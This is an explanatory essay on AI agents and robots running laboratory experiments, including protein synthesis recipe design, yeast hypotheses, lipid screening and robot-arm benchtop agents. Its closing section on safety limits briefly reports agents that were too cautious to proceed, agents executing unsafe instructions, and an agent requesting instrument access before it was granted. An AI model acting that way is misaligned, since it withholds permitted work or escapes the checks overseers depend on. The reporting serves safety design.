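The experiments ran on plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Three of the 24 columns held known amounts of the protein for calibration, and the other 336 wells held four copies each of 78 recipes, plus controls. Each well contained 20 microlitres, less than half a drop. The laboratory's standard protocol set the contents of nine microlitres (extract, DNA and a basic buffer), and GPT-5 chose what went into the other 11 from a list of available ingredients. Robots mixed the recipes and usually kept the plates at 30 °C for 20 hours, and then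 a plate reader measured the glow.

A program checked GPT-5's design files before the robots ran them. It checked for the right layout, controls and number of copies, and for ingredients and volumes that the machines could handle. Some designs failed, so the team requested twice as many as it needed. Of the 480 plates that ran, only two had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 had changed the fixed buffer volume, which overfilled the wells. In the other, it had converted units incorrectly, and the wells contained only glucose and ribose. The program could catch designs that the machines couldn't run, but it could not assess how promising a recipe was. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots.

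### Six steps in six months

Smith and colleagues call each round a step. GPT-5 designed Step 0 without any data or example recipes. After each step it received the measured yields, and it used them to design the next plates. Meanwhile, people kept changing the laboratory around it:

| Step | Plates | Recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted the stock solutions to reduce random variation |
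| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change reported |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA template, better extract, internet access, a computer, a rival team's paper, more detailed data |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts' marking scheme for selecting among GPT-5's designs |

Some of these changes were repairs. According to GPT-5's notes on Step 0, yields from copies of the same recipe had a spread of more than 40% of the average. Staff diluted solutions that the dispenser handled badly and replaced others that formed solids, and the typical spread fell to 17%.

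GPT-5 also proposed ingredients that the laboratory didn't stock. It suggested so many that the team asked it to rank them. The team then bought those that were for sale, and the best recipes included several of them.

The big jump in performance came in Step 3, when many recipes beat the best published cost for this type of plate. But several things had changed at once. Staff had switched to a different DNA template and improved the way they made the extract. GPT-5 could now search the internet and analyse data on a computer. It had also received a preprint by Olsen and colleagues at Northwestern University that described the recipe it was supposed to beat. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* rightly notes that these changes make it difficult to say what caused the gains.

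OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), dates the success from when GPT-5 had "the relevant paper and tools", and describes the other changes only as protocol improvements that required human oversight. The announcement and the paper's discussion section both give the campaign's size as more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, but the paper's results section gives 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. Both work out at about 62 different recipes per plate, so the larger figure probably includes another 100 plates of the same kind, perhaps test runs or plates whose data never went back to GPT-5. Neither source explains the difference. The smaller figure isn't exact, since the six steps add up to only 28,008 recipes, and the number of different recipes can't be larger than that sum.

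### Where the 40% came from

The published recipe, called RFopt, costs $698 per gram of protein. The cheapest recipe from the campaign costs $422. Multiplying each by its yield gives the cost per litre, and the paper's figures for reagents (everything except extract and DNA) allow a further split:

| | RFopt | Cheapest new recipe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract and DNA, per litre | $1,532 | $1,204 | −21% |
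| Reagents, per litre | $144 | $79 | −45% |
| Total cost per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 | −23% |
| Yield, grams per litre | 2.4 | 3.04 | +27% |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 | −40% |

Roughly half of the saving therefore comes from a cheaper mixture and half from a higher yield.

Smith and colleagues used Olsen's prices wherever they could, so their mixture is cheaper mainly because it contains less of the expensive ingredients. Extract and DNA account for about $330 of the $393 saved per litre. RFopt contains 30% extract and 8.7 nanomoles of DNA per litre, whereas all six of the best new recipes contain 25% extract and 5 nanomoles of DNA. These lower doses were standard in the laboratory's protocol, so GPT-5 probably didn't choose them. Using less extract saves money only if the yield holds up, and here it rose.

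The higher yield is harder to attribute, because it could come from GPT-5's recipe, the better extract, the new DNA template or a mixture of all three. The obvious test would be to make RFopt at Ginkgo with the new extract and DNA, alongside the new recipe. Smith and colleagues give only the published figures for RFopt, which come from another laboratory with its own extract and a slightly smaller reaction volume. If RFopt also reached 3 grams per litre at Ginkgo, GPT-5's recipe would not explain the higher yield.

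Also, the record yields came from 2-millilitre tubes that people filled by hand, not from the robots' plates. The team began using the tubes after Step 3 to retest promising recipes. Protein synthesis needs oxygen, and the liquid in the tubes has five times as much surface for its volume as the liquid in the 384-well plates. RFopt makes 2.4 grams per litre in tubes and only about 0.25 in plates. The cheapest new recipe makes 3.04 in tubes and 0.29 in plates.

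Another of the new recipes costs only slightly more, at $430 per gram, and makes 0.72 grams per litre in plates, almost three times as much as RFopt. Its results varied a lot between replicates, with a standard deviation of 0.38. That recipe may be more useful for laboratories that run this reaction on robots. Of the six finalists, the recipe that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in plates. This suggests that plate yields are a poor guide to cost in tubes, which limits the benefit of running thousands of plate tests.

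GPT-5 did contribute useful knowledge. Before seeing the Northwestern paper, it suggested potassium phosphate, ribose and nucleoside monophosphates (cheap precursors of RNA's building blocks). All three were crucial to RFopt. The cheapest new recipe resembles RFopt but has 50% more ribose and about a fifth as much of three of the nucleoside monophosphates. It replaces the fourth with guanine, a swap the Northwestern team had already reported.

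Nobody ran a second campaign with recipes chosen by a Bayesian optimiser, by a chemist or at random, so it is unknown how much better GPT-5 was than these alternatives, and there is no acceleration factor. Smith and colleagues believe that so many experiments would have been impossible in this time without a laboratory driven by a language model. The robots clearly made the scale possible, but they could have tested just as many random recipes. GPT-5's value therefore depends on the quality of its choices. The only evidence of that quality in the paper is the improvement from step to step, which coincided with all the other changes.

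The results also cover a single protein. When the team tried one of the new recipes on 12 others, six appeared on a standard gel and nine in a more sensitive test. But Ginkgo already sells the improved mixture, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* (Buntz, 2026).

### Five days of incubation

In the hypothetical cell biology campaign described earlier, waiting for cells to grow took up half of each round. In the Ginkgo campaign, six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, less than 3% of six months, so the campaign would have taken almost as long even if the reaction had been instantaneous. Step 0's 146 plates probably went through in several batches, so the true share is somewhat higher.

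Steps 3 to 5 took two months in total, so the first three steps must have taken about four months. The average time per step therefore fell from around 40 days to 20, while output rose from two plates a day to four. The average step still took more than 20 times as long as its incubation.

Smith and colleagues don't say where the rest of the time went, but their list of who did what gives some idea. Eight people made batches of extract, which involves growing bacteria, washing them and breaking them open. Another eight loaded and unloaded materials or did the manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. An outside company produced the DNA. When the laboratory was busy with other work, plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. Much of that time probably went on set-up, in which case a second campaign on the same system could go considerably faster. GPT-5 took over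 most of the experimental design, but people still made the extract and mixed the solutions at their own speed.

### Eve's new hypotheses about yeast

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used a language model to help find out how yeast works. Unlike GPT-5's search for a cheaper mixture, this requires explanations as well as good results. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how they equipped the robot scientist Eve for this work.

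A logic program and a statistical model, not the language model, generated the hypotheses. The logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, such as groups of mutants that are sensitive to a certain poison. The statistical model then linked these patterns to the mutants' measured amino acid levels. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that yeast with less arginine inside its cells resists caffeine better.

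Three agents running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, planned the tests of each selected hypothesis. The first wrote several plans, the second picked the best, and the third turned it into a file for the machines. Eve then grew yeast for 20 hours with the nutrient, the poison, both or neither, and again with a different amino acid as a control. A mass spectrometer measured what had accumulated inside the cells. People reviewed every plan for safety, prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some of the plates and carried files between computers that were not on a network.

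The team tested eight hypotheses this way and a ninth on data it already had:

| Nutrient added | Source of stress | Predicted growth under stress | Observed growth | Did the nutrient build up in the cells? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Worse | Worse | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Worse | Worse | No clear rise |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Worse | Better, but the control helped more | No clear rise |
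| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Better | Worse, as with the control | Unclear |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Worse | Better | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Better | No clear effect | Yes |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Better | No clear effect | Yes |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Better | Better | No |
| Proline | Formic acid | Worse | No clear effect | Unclear |

Six of the nine experiments showed a clear effect, and three of those six matched the predictions about growth, about what one would expect by chance. Nine tests are too few to tell whether the hypotheses were better than guesses.

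The experiments found interactions that, as far as the team knows, nobody had described before. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53%, and each millimole of arginine per litre cut it by a further 19% beyond the two separate effects. At five millimoles per litre, this extra reduction would be about 65%, compared with 32% for the control. Lysine strongly protected yeast from concentrated sugar, which was an interesting result even though it was the opposite of the prediction.

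Of the nine hypotheses, only the one about aminoadipate came from Eve's own results. After the first formic acid experiment, software ranked the substances in the cells by how closely they tracked growth, and the team tested the highest-ranked one it had in stock. Zitnik and colleagues call the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal", and this single case fits that description. The ninth hypothesis, about proline, shows a more modest benefit. Proline had been a control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the database already held the data needed to test it.

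In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), Ross King, the study's senior author, predicts that autonomous laboratories will investigate living systems "much faster than is possible today". But the study did not measure speed. It had no human comparison and did not report how long the whole series of experiments took.

### LUMI-lab's search for lipids

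Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions for making a protein, and vaccines and gene-editing treatments can use it to deliver them to cells. It breaks down easily, so drug developers wrap it in tiny fatty particles called lipid nanoparticles. One component, the ionisable lipid, largely determines how well the particle gets its contents into a cell. Chemists can make an enormous number of these lipids by combining different heads and tails, but they can't reliably predict which ones will work.

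A team at the University of Toronto used LUMI-lab, which combines robots with a model trained on molecular structures, to search for lipids that deliver mRNA into cells. In each round, the model picked lipids, robots made and tested them, and the results guided the next choice. Over ten rounds, LUMI-lab made and tested more than 1,700 new lipid nanoparticles. Lipids with bromine atoms in their tails did especially well and delivered mRNA to human lung cells better than the lipids in approved products.

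landau1994 (2026), in *Cell 2026 LUMI-lab*, a summary of the published study, gives a result from animals too. Particles with the best lipid, LUMI-6, edited a gene in 20.3% of the epithelial cells in the lungs of mice. The team has applied for a patent on the system and the lipids, as UHN Research's *Drug Discovery with AI and Robotics* discloses.

The mouse test is stronger evidence than a good result in a dish because the lipid worked in a different species and on a different task from those used in the screening. It is also closer to what doctors need, although a treatment for people would have to pass many more tests.

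The bromine finding could save other chemists time because they can use it without owning LUMI-lab. But calculating an acceleration factor would require a baseline to compare with LUMI-lab's ten rounds and 1,700 particles.

### Hypotheses that people tested

Two other systems, both described in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, develop research ideas while people do the laboratory work. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents based on the language model Gemini. According to Data Party THU's *AI Scientific Assistants Rise*, separate agents generate hypotheses, criticise them, rank them and improve the best ones. Google DeepMind (2026) presents it as a partner for researchers who have too much literature to read. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the data from the experiments it proposes.

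Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might work against leukaemia, and Nature Asia (2026) also credits it with finding new drug targets for liver fibrosis and explaining how antibiotic resistance spreads. Scientists selected hypotheses and tested them in the laboratory. *Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist Graduates from Research Demo to Nature Paper* (LabCritics, 2026) reports that an early version attracted attention in 2025 by arriving at a mechanism of gene transfer between bacteria that human researchers had taken about a decade to find and had not yet published.

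The researchers' decade of work included establishing that the mechanism was real, whereas Co-Scientist only had to propose it. Without their experiments, nobody would have known that its proposal was right. A fairer comparison would count the time from the first question to a confirmed answer for both.

Robin looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It used two language models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Ghareeb (2026), one of its developers, explains in *Robin* that the system proposed existing drugs for the disease, which people then tested in the laboratory. It identified a process in retinal cells that a drug might influence, and a drug nobody had suggested for this condition. It then proposed follow-up experiments on how the drug works, and these pointed to further possible targets. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues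 (2026) add in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the validation included human retinal cells. Any treatment would still need animal and clinical studies.

Robin comes closer to a closed loop than Co-Scientist because the results of one experiment shaped its next proposal. Both systems shorten the design step of a round, and Robin also shortens the analysis, but neither speeds up the laboratory work.

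It is debatable how new the ideas are. In a commentary reported by Clinical Laboratory International, the researcher Elemento observes that the confirmed hypotheses in both papers mostly combine facts from the literature, such as the known action of a drug and a known pathway in a disease. Combining such facts could be very valuable, because no one can read all the literature, but it also makes the system dependent on other people's experiments.

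Publication adds its own delay, which generating hypotheses faster would not shorten. *Nature* received *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Costa and colleagues, 2026) on 20 March 2025 and accepted it almost 14 months later.

### Proteins designed by GPT-6

Until recently, researchers designed proteins with specialised programs such as RFdiffusion, which learn from thousands of known protein structures. In November 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which described proteins that a general language model had designed by reasoning and writing code.

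Given the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialised programs filled in the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The company Onava made 322 of the proteins and found that 35, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with a rate of 19% for RFdiffusion, but that figure comes from RFdiffusion's original paper, and nobody tested the two side by side.

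The average combines very different results for the five targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists 18 hits for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If each target received a fifth of the designs, the success rate ranged from about 28% for IL-17A to less than 2% for TrkA.

For the calendar, the difference between 11% and 19% hardly matters. If each design has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is

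1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory needs to test 26 designs if the success rate is 10.9%, or 15 if it is 19%. Either set fits on one 96-well plate, so the laboratory can test it in a single round. At the rate for TrkA, a hard target, it would need about 190 designs.

In a second experiment, GPT-6 rewrote parts of antibodies that already bound their targets, which should be easier than the first task. It rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. It also redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs, and 179 of those 272 versions (66%) bound.

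Binding is only the first requirement for a drug. As oaoage notes, the protein must also avoid affecting other molecules, remain stable, have the intended effect and be safe. The tests show that a general language model can contribute to a task that used to require a specialised one. The 10.9% success rate is for the language model and the specialised programs together, because the programs chose the candidates.

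### Why a correct prediction does not confirm the explanation

*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems for research by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), ranks laboratory tests above a language model's judgment of its own work because physical tests are much harder to fool. It notes that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct answers from flawed ones when grading ChemCrow's results. But a laboratory test checks only what it measures, so it may confirm an AI system's prediction without testing the explanation that usually comes with it.

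Suppose explanations A and B could both account for a result. The rules of probability then give

odds of A against B after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if A is true / chance of the result if B is true)

If both explanations predict the result equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, no matter how well the experiment was done or how often it is repeated.

Eve tested the hypothesis that glutamate builds up inside yeast cells and makes them more sensitive to spermine. Growth fell as predicted, but it would also have fallen if the cells had turned the glutamate into another substance that did the damage. Eve saw no clear build-up of glutamate. If the chance of that result were 10% under the original explanation and 80% under the alternative, it would multiply the odds of the alternative relative to the original by eight. Brunnsåker and colleagues also suspect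 that such a substance was involved. They could notice the problem only because they had measured the contents of the cells as well as their growth.

Eve made three correct predictions about growth, but the expected build-up appeared only for the one about arginine and caffeine. Even that build-up doesn't prove that arginine acts directly. The team thinks the effect probably involves TORC1, a protein complex that controls growth, but the experiment did not test this.

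The apparent rescue by aminoadipate could have an even simpler cause. Aminoadipate and formic acid are both highly toxic to yeast. If each alone reduced growth to 20% of normal and they acted independently, the two together should leave 20% of 20%, or 4%. But if the yeast always reached 8% before any poison took full effect, growth would be twice what the analysis expected. This would look like a rescue, although neither substance protected the cells from the other. Brunnsåker and colleagues mention this kind of saturation as a possibility.

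GPT-5's explanations have a different weakness. In Step 5, recipes with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for those without. GPT-5 attributed this to spermidine stabilising RNA and DNA and helping the protein-making machinery. However, GPT-5 also chose which recipes got spermidine. If it tended to add spermidine to recipes that already had a good buffer, the buffer could explain the difference. The many thousands of wells make the two medians precise but don't remove this problem. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible and say that they need further experiments.

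A first check would be to make the same recipes with and without spermidine. This would show whether spermidine raises the yield, but not how. Measuring whether RNA lasts longer in the mixtures that contain spermidine would test the proposed mechanism. Similarly, a protein designed by GPT-6 may bind its target in a different place from the intended one. A binding test can't detect this, so checking it requires the structure of the two proteins bound together.

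A laboratory that makes the same fluorescent protein with the same extract can use the cheaper mixture without knowing why it works. The explanation becomes important when conditions change, for example when the laboratory wants to make a protein that the recipe produces badly. A wrong explanation can then misdirect several rounds of experiments. Testing the explanation beforehand usually takes at least one extra round, and researchers who judge a campaign only by its best result have little reason to run it.

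## Tests of robots and AI agents at the laboratory bench

In the Ginkgo campaign, as in most self-driving laboratories, machines repeated a few operations that engineers had prepared, and people did the rest by hand. In 2026, several teams tested whether an AI agent with an ordinary robot arm could take over more of the manual work, including work on equipment designed for people.

A robot that handles samples quickly or at night would shorten the preparation and measurement steps of each round. An agent that can program the robot for a new experiment would shorten the set-up, which often takes much longer than any round.

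### Why handling is hard to automate

A factory robot can repeat one motion on identical parts, but a robot at a laboratory bench may have to handle a beaker, then a vial, then a Petri dish with a loose lid. These vessels are often transparent, which makes them hard for a camera to locate. When the robot pours a liquid, some keeps flowing for a moment after it tips the vessel back. Many instruments have knobs, drawers and doors but no computer connection.

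Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, describe what a robot must do to load a plate of samples into a liquid chromatograph, a task that takes a person a few seconds. The robot has to release a spring-loaded catch, pull the drawer straight out and work out how far it has opened. It then has to lower the plate into a holder to within a millimetre, although the camera shows little of the space inside.

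The robot can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu and colleagues distinguish between the conditions that software commands, those that occur and those that an instrument measures. If a pipette draws up air instead of acid, the software may still record that it added acid. The mistake then shows up only in the final measurement, where it looks like a problem with the chemistry. By then the robot has used up the material and done the later steps for nothing. Bai and colleagues found that some of their devices failed without reporting any error.

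### How errors compound

If each operation succeeds with probability *p* and one failure ruins the experiment, the chance that *n* operations all succeed is

*P* = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

At 99% per operation, 20 operations succeed 82% of the time, a figure that Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LabApprentice*, quote from a review by Cooper and colleagues. Longer experiments fare much worse:

| Success per operation | 20 operations | 100 operations | 255 operations |
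|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 77% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

The length in the last column is realistic for a laboratory experiment. One in *Self-Building Labs* took 236 commands on a pipetting robot and 19 stages of work by a robotic arm.

Making every operation ten times as reliable is difficult. It may be easier to check each operation and repeat the ones that failed. If a check notices a share *d* of the failures and the robot gets one more try, the success rate per operation becomes

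*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

With *p* = 0.99 and *d* = 0.9, each operation succeeds 99.9% of the time, and 20 operations again succeed 98% of the time. Adding a fairly good check therefore improves reliability as much as cutting the robot's failure rate to a tenth. This only works for mistakes the robot can undo, such as dropping a lid, and not for those it can't, such as pouring acid into the wrong beaker.

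### LabApprentice: an agent that keeps its own programs

Xu, Jia and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame built LabApprentice around this kind of checking. Their bench has one robot arm with a two-fingered gripper, three cameras, a balance, a stirring hot plate and a potentiostat, which measures how well a sample conducts electricity. They did not modify the instruments. The hot plate, for example, has no computer connection, so the arm turns its knob while a camera reads the display.

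The agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5. It looks at still pictures of the bench, writes a program, runs it and looks again. The language model never changes, and each run is a new session whose only memory of earlier runs is a folder where the agent has saved programs, written instructions and measurements of the bench.

After each experimental step, the agent must write down its prediction of the result, for instance that a dish now holds 4 grams of water. It may read the balance only after that, and it then records whether the prediction was right. A mistake therefore shows up at the step that caused it, and the agent can't change its prediction to fit the reading.

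One of the tasks was to split water between two dishes, to within half a gram of a target. In the third run, the agent measured that about 0.8 grams of water arrived after it told the arm to stop, which was enough on its own to miss the target. It saved a rule to stop pouring that many grams earlier. None of the first three runs hit the target in both dishes, but the fourth and fifth did, with a single pour into each.

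The table gives the time the agent spent thinking and programming plus the time the arm spent moving. The controls repeated the second version of each task without any saved programs.

| Task | First run | Last run | Saving | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour 20 to 30 g of water | 21 min 22 s | 8 min 40 s | 59% | 23 min 12 s |
| Heat a beaker and reweigh it | 25 min 7 s | 19 min 37 s | 22% | 25 min 22 s |
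| Split water between two dishes | 48 min 23 s | 22 min 17 s | 54% | 78 min 46 s |
| Calibrate two measuring cells | 20 min 14 s | 15 min 27 s | 24% | Stopped after it cracked a cell |

In pouring and splitting, the control runs, which could not use saved programs, took 1.6 to 3.5 times as long as runs with the same targets that could. In heating, the control took 1.3 times as long. The position of the vessels or the target changed between runs, so the agent was not just replaying a recording.

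At least 84% of the time saved in each task came from less thinking and programming. The arm itself hardly got faster. Its motion during pouring took 3 minutes 5 seconds in the first run and 2 minutes 34 seconds in the last. The table also leaves out waiting time. In total elapsed time, the second heating run took slightly longer than the first, almost 37 minutes instead of under 36, because the heating steps lasted longer and the operator had to deal with a fault. Pouring 25 grams of water still took nearly nine minutes, while a person would need perhaps one. The agent's language model use for that run cost $2.30.

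The team then asked the agent to make a hydrogel (a soft, water-rich solid) that conducts electricity, a task closer to real research. The agent had to mix a conducting polymer into a prepared stock, pour the mixture into two moulds, heat them for two hours and measure the gels. It used 13 of its 14 saved programs, including the pouring program from the first task and one for the potentiostat that it had written after reading the manufacturer's help files. At one point the agent was operating as if the gripper held a lid, but camera pictures showed the lid on the bench. The arm picked it up again and the run continued.

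The run took four hours and met all eight criteria. Heating and stirring took about two hours, thinking and programming 55 minutes, moving the arm 33 minutes, and waiting for the operator 21 minutes. If the agent had needed no time for thinking and programming, the run would still have taken over three hours, a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

The gels are weaker evidence of skill. Both came from the same mixture, but their conductivities were 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre. A gel that the researchers made by hand reached 0.71. Published values for similar gels run from 0.01 to 2.2, so almost any gel that conducted would have fallen within that range.

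Each version of a task ran only once under each condition, so one lucky or unlucky run could change a ratio considerably. In splitting, for instance, the second run was only 11 seconds faster than the first. All the runs used one bench, one operator and one model. The operator refilled and exchanged vessels, moved the potentiostat's cables and wiped up spills. The researchers corrected some of the agent's written notes between runs but did not change its programs.

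### Self-Building Labs: an agent that sets up the laboratory

LabApprentice starts with a bench that people have arranged, whereas Bai and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and the University of Amsterdam, want the agent to arrange the bench too. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra photographs of a laboratory, the model numbers of its devices and access to the devices' software. The agent used these to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory in which it could rehearse movements without breaking anything.

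Large movements usually worked on the real robot straight away, but the agent had to practise gripping and inserting on the real equipment, because a one-millimetre error in the digital twin is enough to jam a plate. Fine insertion succeeded only once the robot could measure force and torque, because the cameras had not shown clearly enough when two parts were touching.

In the main test, the agent made cadmium sulphide quantum dots from 48 recipes, each in two wells. People prepared the stock solutions and approved the plan. The agent wrote the program for the pipetting robot, and the arm then carried the plate to a sealing machine and a plate reader, which kept it at 60 °C for eight hours while measuring the wells' glow. The most alkaline recipes glowed most strongly. This was a long sequence for an agent to complete on real machines, but the agent went through it only once and didn't close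 the loop by using the results to plan another round.

The agent also learned to run an existing chemistry machine in Amsterdam that pumps liquids through thin tubes. It built a twin and a model of the machine's 28 channels in about 90 minutes, then improved the model with physical trials. In 12 new tests, each lasting five to ten minutes, it predicted to within 1.4 seconds when the liquid would pass a sensor. On a third set-up, the agent found that a stirring device had no holder for its vials. It designed and 3D-printed one, and a robot arm put it in place.

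An agent that has to observe, reason and write code before every movement is too slow for a chemical reaction already under way. Bai and colleagues therefore had their agent turn each successful sequence of movements into an ordinary script, which runs without the language model and returns control to the agent only if something unexpected happens. Xu, Jia and colleagues used much the same solution.

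This approach mainly shortens the set-up. The *LabApprentice* paper cites a mobile-robot workflow with unmodified instruments that took over a year to develop and debug. If an agent could do such work in a week, the gain would be larger than any from faster pouring. But *Self-Building Labs* does not compare the agent's set-up time with how long engineers would take to do the same job, and it names measuring the reduction in engineering effort as the next step. Some of the most ambitious parts exist only in simulation, such as a mobile robot that carries a rack of vials between workstations and another that takes samples up and down a building by lift.

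### Learning from earlier attempts

LabEvolver, from Peking University, gives the agent less freedom. People wrote the robot's basic skills, and the agent decides which to use and with what settings. After each trial, it saves lessons and the situations in which they applied. One lesson is to start by adding about 8 grams of acid when a solution has a pH of 7.74 and the target is around 5.

*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such lessons cut the time needed to adjust pH by 48.2%. The safety software also had to block 60% fewer actions. In a harder task, adjusting pH and conductivity together, the agent added reagent about half as many times. LabEvolver can therefore reduce the number of physical steps, whereas LabApprentice mostly reduces programming work.

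WetRobo is a kit that biologists can assemble without training a neural network themselves. It contains a robot arm, instructions for an AI agent, and recordings of people steering the arm by remote control. *WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026) tested the kit with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on three tasks: lifting the lid of a Petri dish, removing the cap of a bottle, and opening an incubator door.

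The agent removed the cap in two laboratories, Lab X and Lab Y. It took 62 minutes to get its first grip in Lab X and 49 minutes in Lab Y, where the gripper closed on nothing three times. A neural network that turns camera images directly into movements, trained on 25 demonstrations from Lab X, also removed the cap there but failed in Lab Y. Lab Y was a hard test for the network because it had a different gripper and lighting, and the network received no new training there, while the agent could practise.

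Opening the door was the hardest task. In Lab X, the agent misjudged the door's angle because it relied partly on shadows, and it succeeded only after switching to depth measurements. Xu, Jia and colleagues report that the first opening took 2 hours 40 minutes. Once the program existed, the robot opened the door again in 3 minutes 27 seconds, about 46 times as fast. In Lab Y, the robot could not line itself up reliably, so it returned to its starting position and left the door closed.

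The factor of 46 was measured with the same door, cameras and room. LabApprentice's savings are much smaller and more informative, because the vessels had moved or the target had changed. Neither study tested whether programs from one laboratory save time in another.

### Plans that the machines can't carry out

An agent can fail even when the hardware works, because it may send a protocol that cannot be carried out. In *Stress-testing large language model agents in a robotic chemistry laboratory* (2026), Guo, Sun and colleagues let agents use the workstations of an automated laboratory as ready-made skills. According to Xu and colleagues, experts judged only 24.9% of the agents' 607 protocols to be executable, and agents have trouble respecting constraints on vessels, volumes and safety.

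That is about 151 usable protocols. One impossible volume is enough to spoil a protocol, so the share of individual steps that were wrong may have been much lower than three quarters. If each protocol had ten steps and errors occurred at random, a success rate of 87% per step would produce the same share of usable protocols.

GPT-5's designs for Ginkgo rarely had serious errors when they were run, but a program had already rejected faulty designs, and the plates all had the same format. An agent that can freely combine many workstations can make many more kinds of errors.

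AFMBench, an older test, used a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, set 100 tasks, from simple operations to taking an image and calculating how rough the surface is. GPT-4o completed 65% of them and GPT-3.5 32.8%. GPT-4o got 88.3% right on tasks that needed only the microscope's documentation, but 23.3% on those that also required analysing an image.

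Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored highest on earlier tests of materials knowledge, yet it failed about half of the microscope tasks. A model can evidently do well on such tests and still operate an instrument badly. Even GPT-4o deviated from its instructions in 15% of cases, which is worrying because the microscope has a fragile tip.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a baseline and don't show what agents can do now. A newer model would probably score much higher, but its score might not be a good guide to how well it does other work. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) makes this point about microscopy benchmarks in its title.

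### Limits on what an agent may do

An agent that writes its own programs can write a dangerous one. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models carried out unsafe instructions, and conclude that safety must not depend on the model refusing them. The teams therefore put the safety limits in separate software that the agent is not supposed to change.

In LabApprentice, every arm movement passes through one such program. It rejects movements faster than 30 degrees per second, movements that start more than 2 degrees from the arm's measured position, and straight-line movements longer than 20 centimetres. It can also keep the gripper above the bench and away from obstacles. However, the program relies on the agent for the obstacles' positions, so it can't protect a beaker that the agent has overlooked. WetRobo forbids certain zones and limits the size of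 each movement, and the robot pauses before touching anything so that the agent can check the pictures.

A robot can move safely and still do something that makes no sense in the experiment, so LabEvolver's safety software also checks whether a command is complete, fits the current stage and is physically possible. For example, it stops the arm from picking up the pH meter while still holding a test tube. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) recommends putting a translator with fixed rules between the language model and the machines, so that the machines never run the model's free text directly.

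A plan can also change between approval and execution. Bai and colleagues prevent this by recording a digital fingerprint of the pipetting program, and the laboratory's software runs only the version that matches it. The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) checks the commands against the current state of a digital twin just before they run. When a person supervises the run, the approval covers only the script that passed this check.

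Liu and colleagues' agent, which chose samples for a chromatograph, needed the researcher's permission once per campaign rather than for each measurement. The researcher approves the goal, the method, the samples and the maximum number of injections, and separately switches on the agent's access to the instrument. An emergency stop overrides both. The agent may read data freely, but the software checks every request that would change something in the laboratory. The software refused 12 requests during the first 52 minutes, including one made before the researcher had given the agent access.

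After that, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. It submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results, so one approval covered roughly a working day of measurements. When the researcher wanted to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30, the interface offered no way to do it, and the change was made directly in the campaign's record, bypassing the approval procedure. The limit therefore depends on people choosing not to change it this way.

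Agents also need to know when to ask for help. LabApprentice's agent can ask the operator to check the bench or to do something that the arm can't. In the splitting task, its requests fell from three in each of the first two runs to none in the fifth. In the Amsterdam machine, an operator had to help because camera pictures alone could not show how deep a needle should go into a vial. Bai and colleagues also saw agents that were too cautious to get on with the task, or that argued with each other until a person stepped in. They add that agents work too fast for people to inspect everything they do, so someone has to decide which questions are worth interrupting a researcher for.

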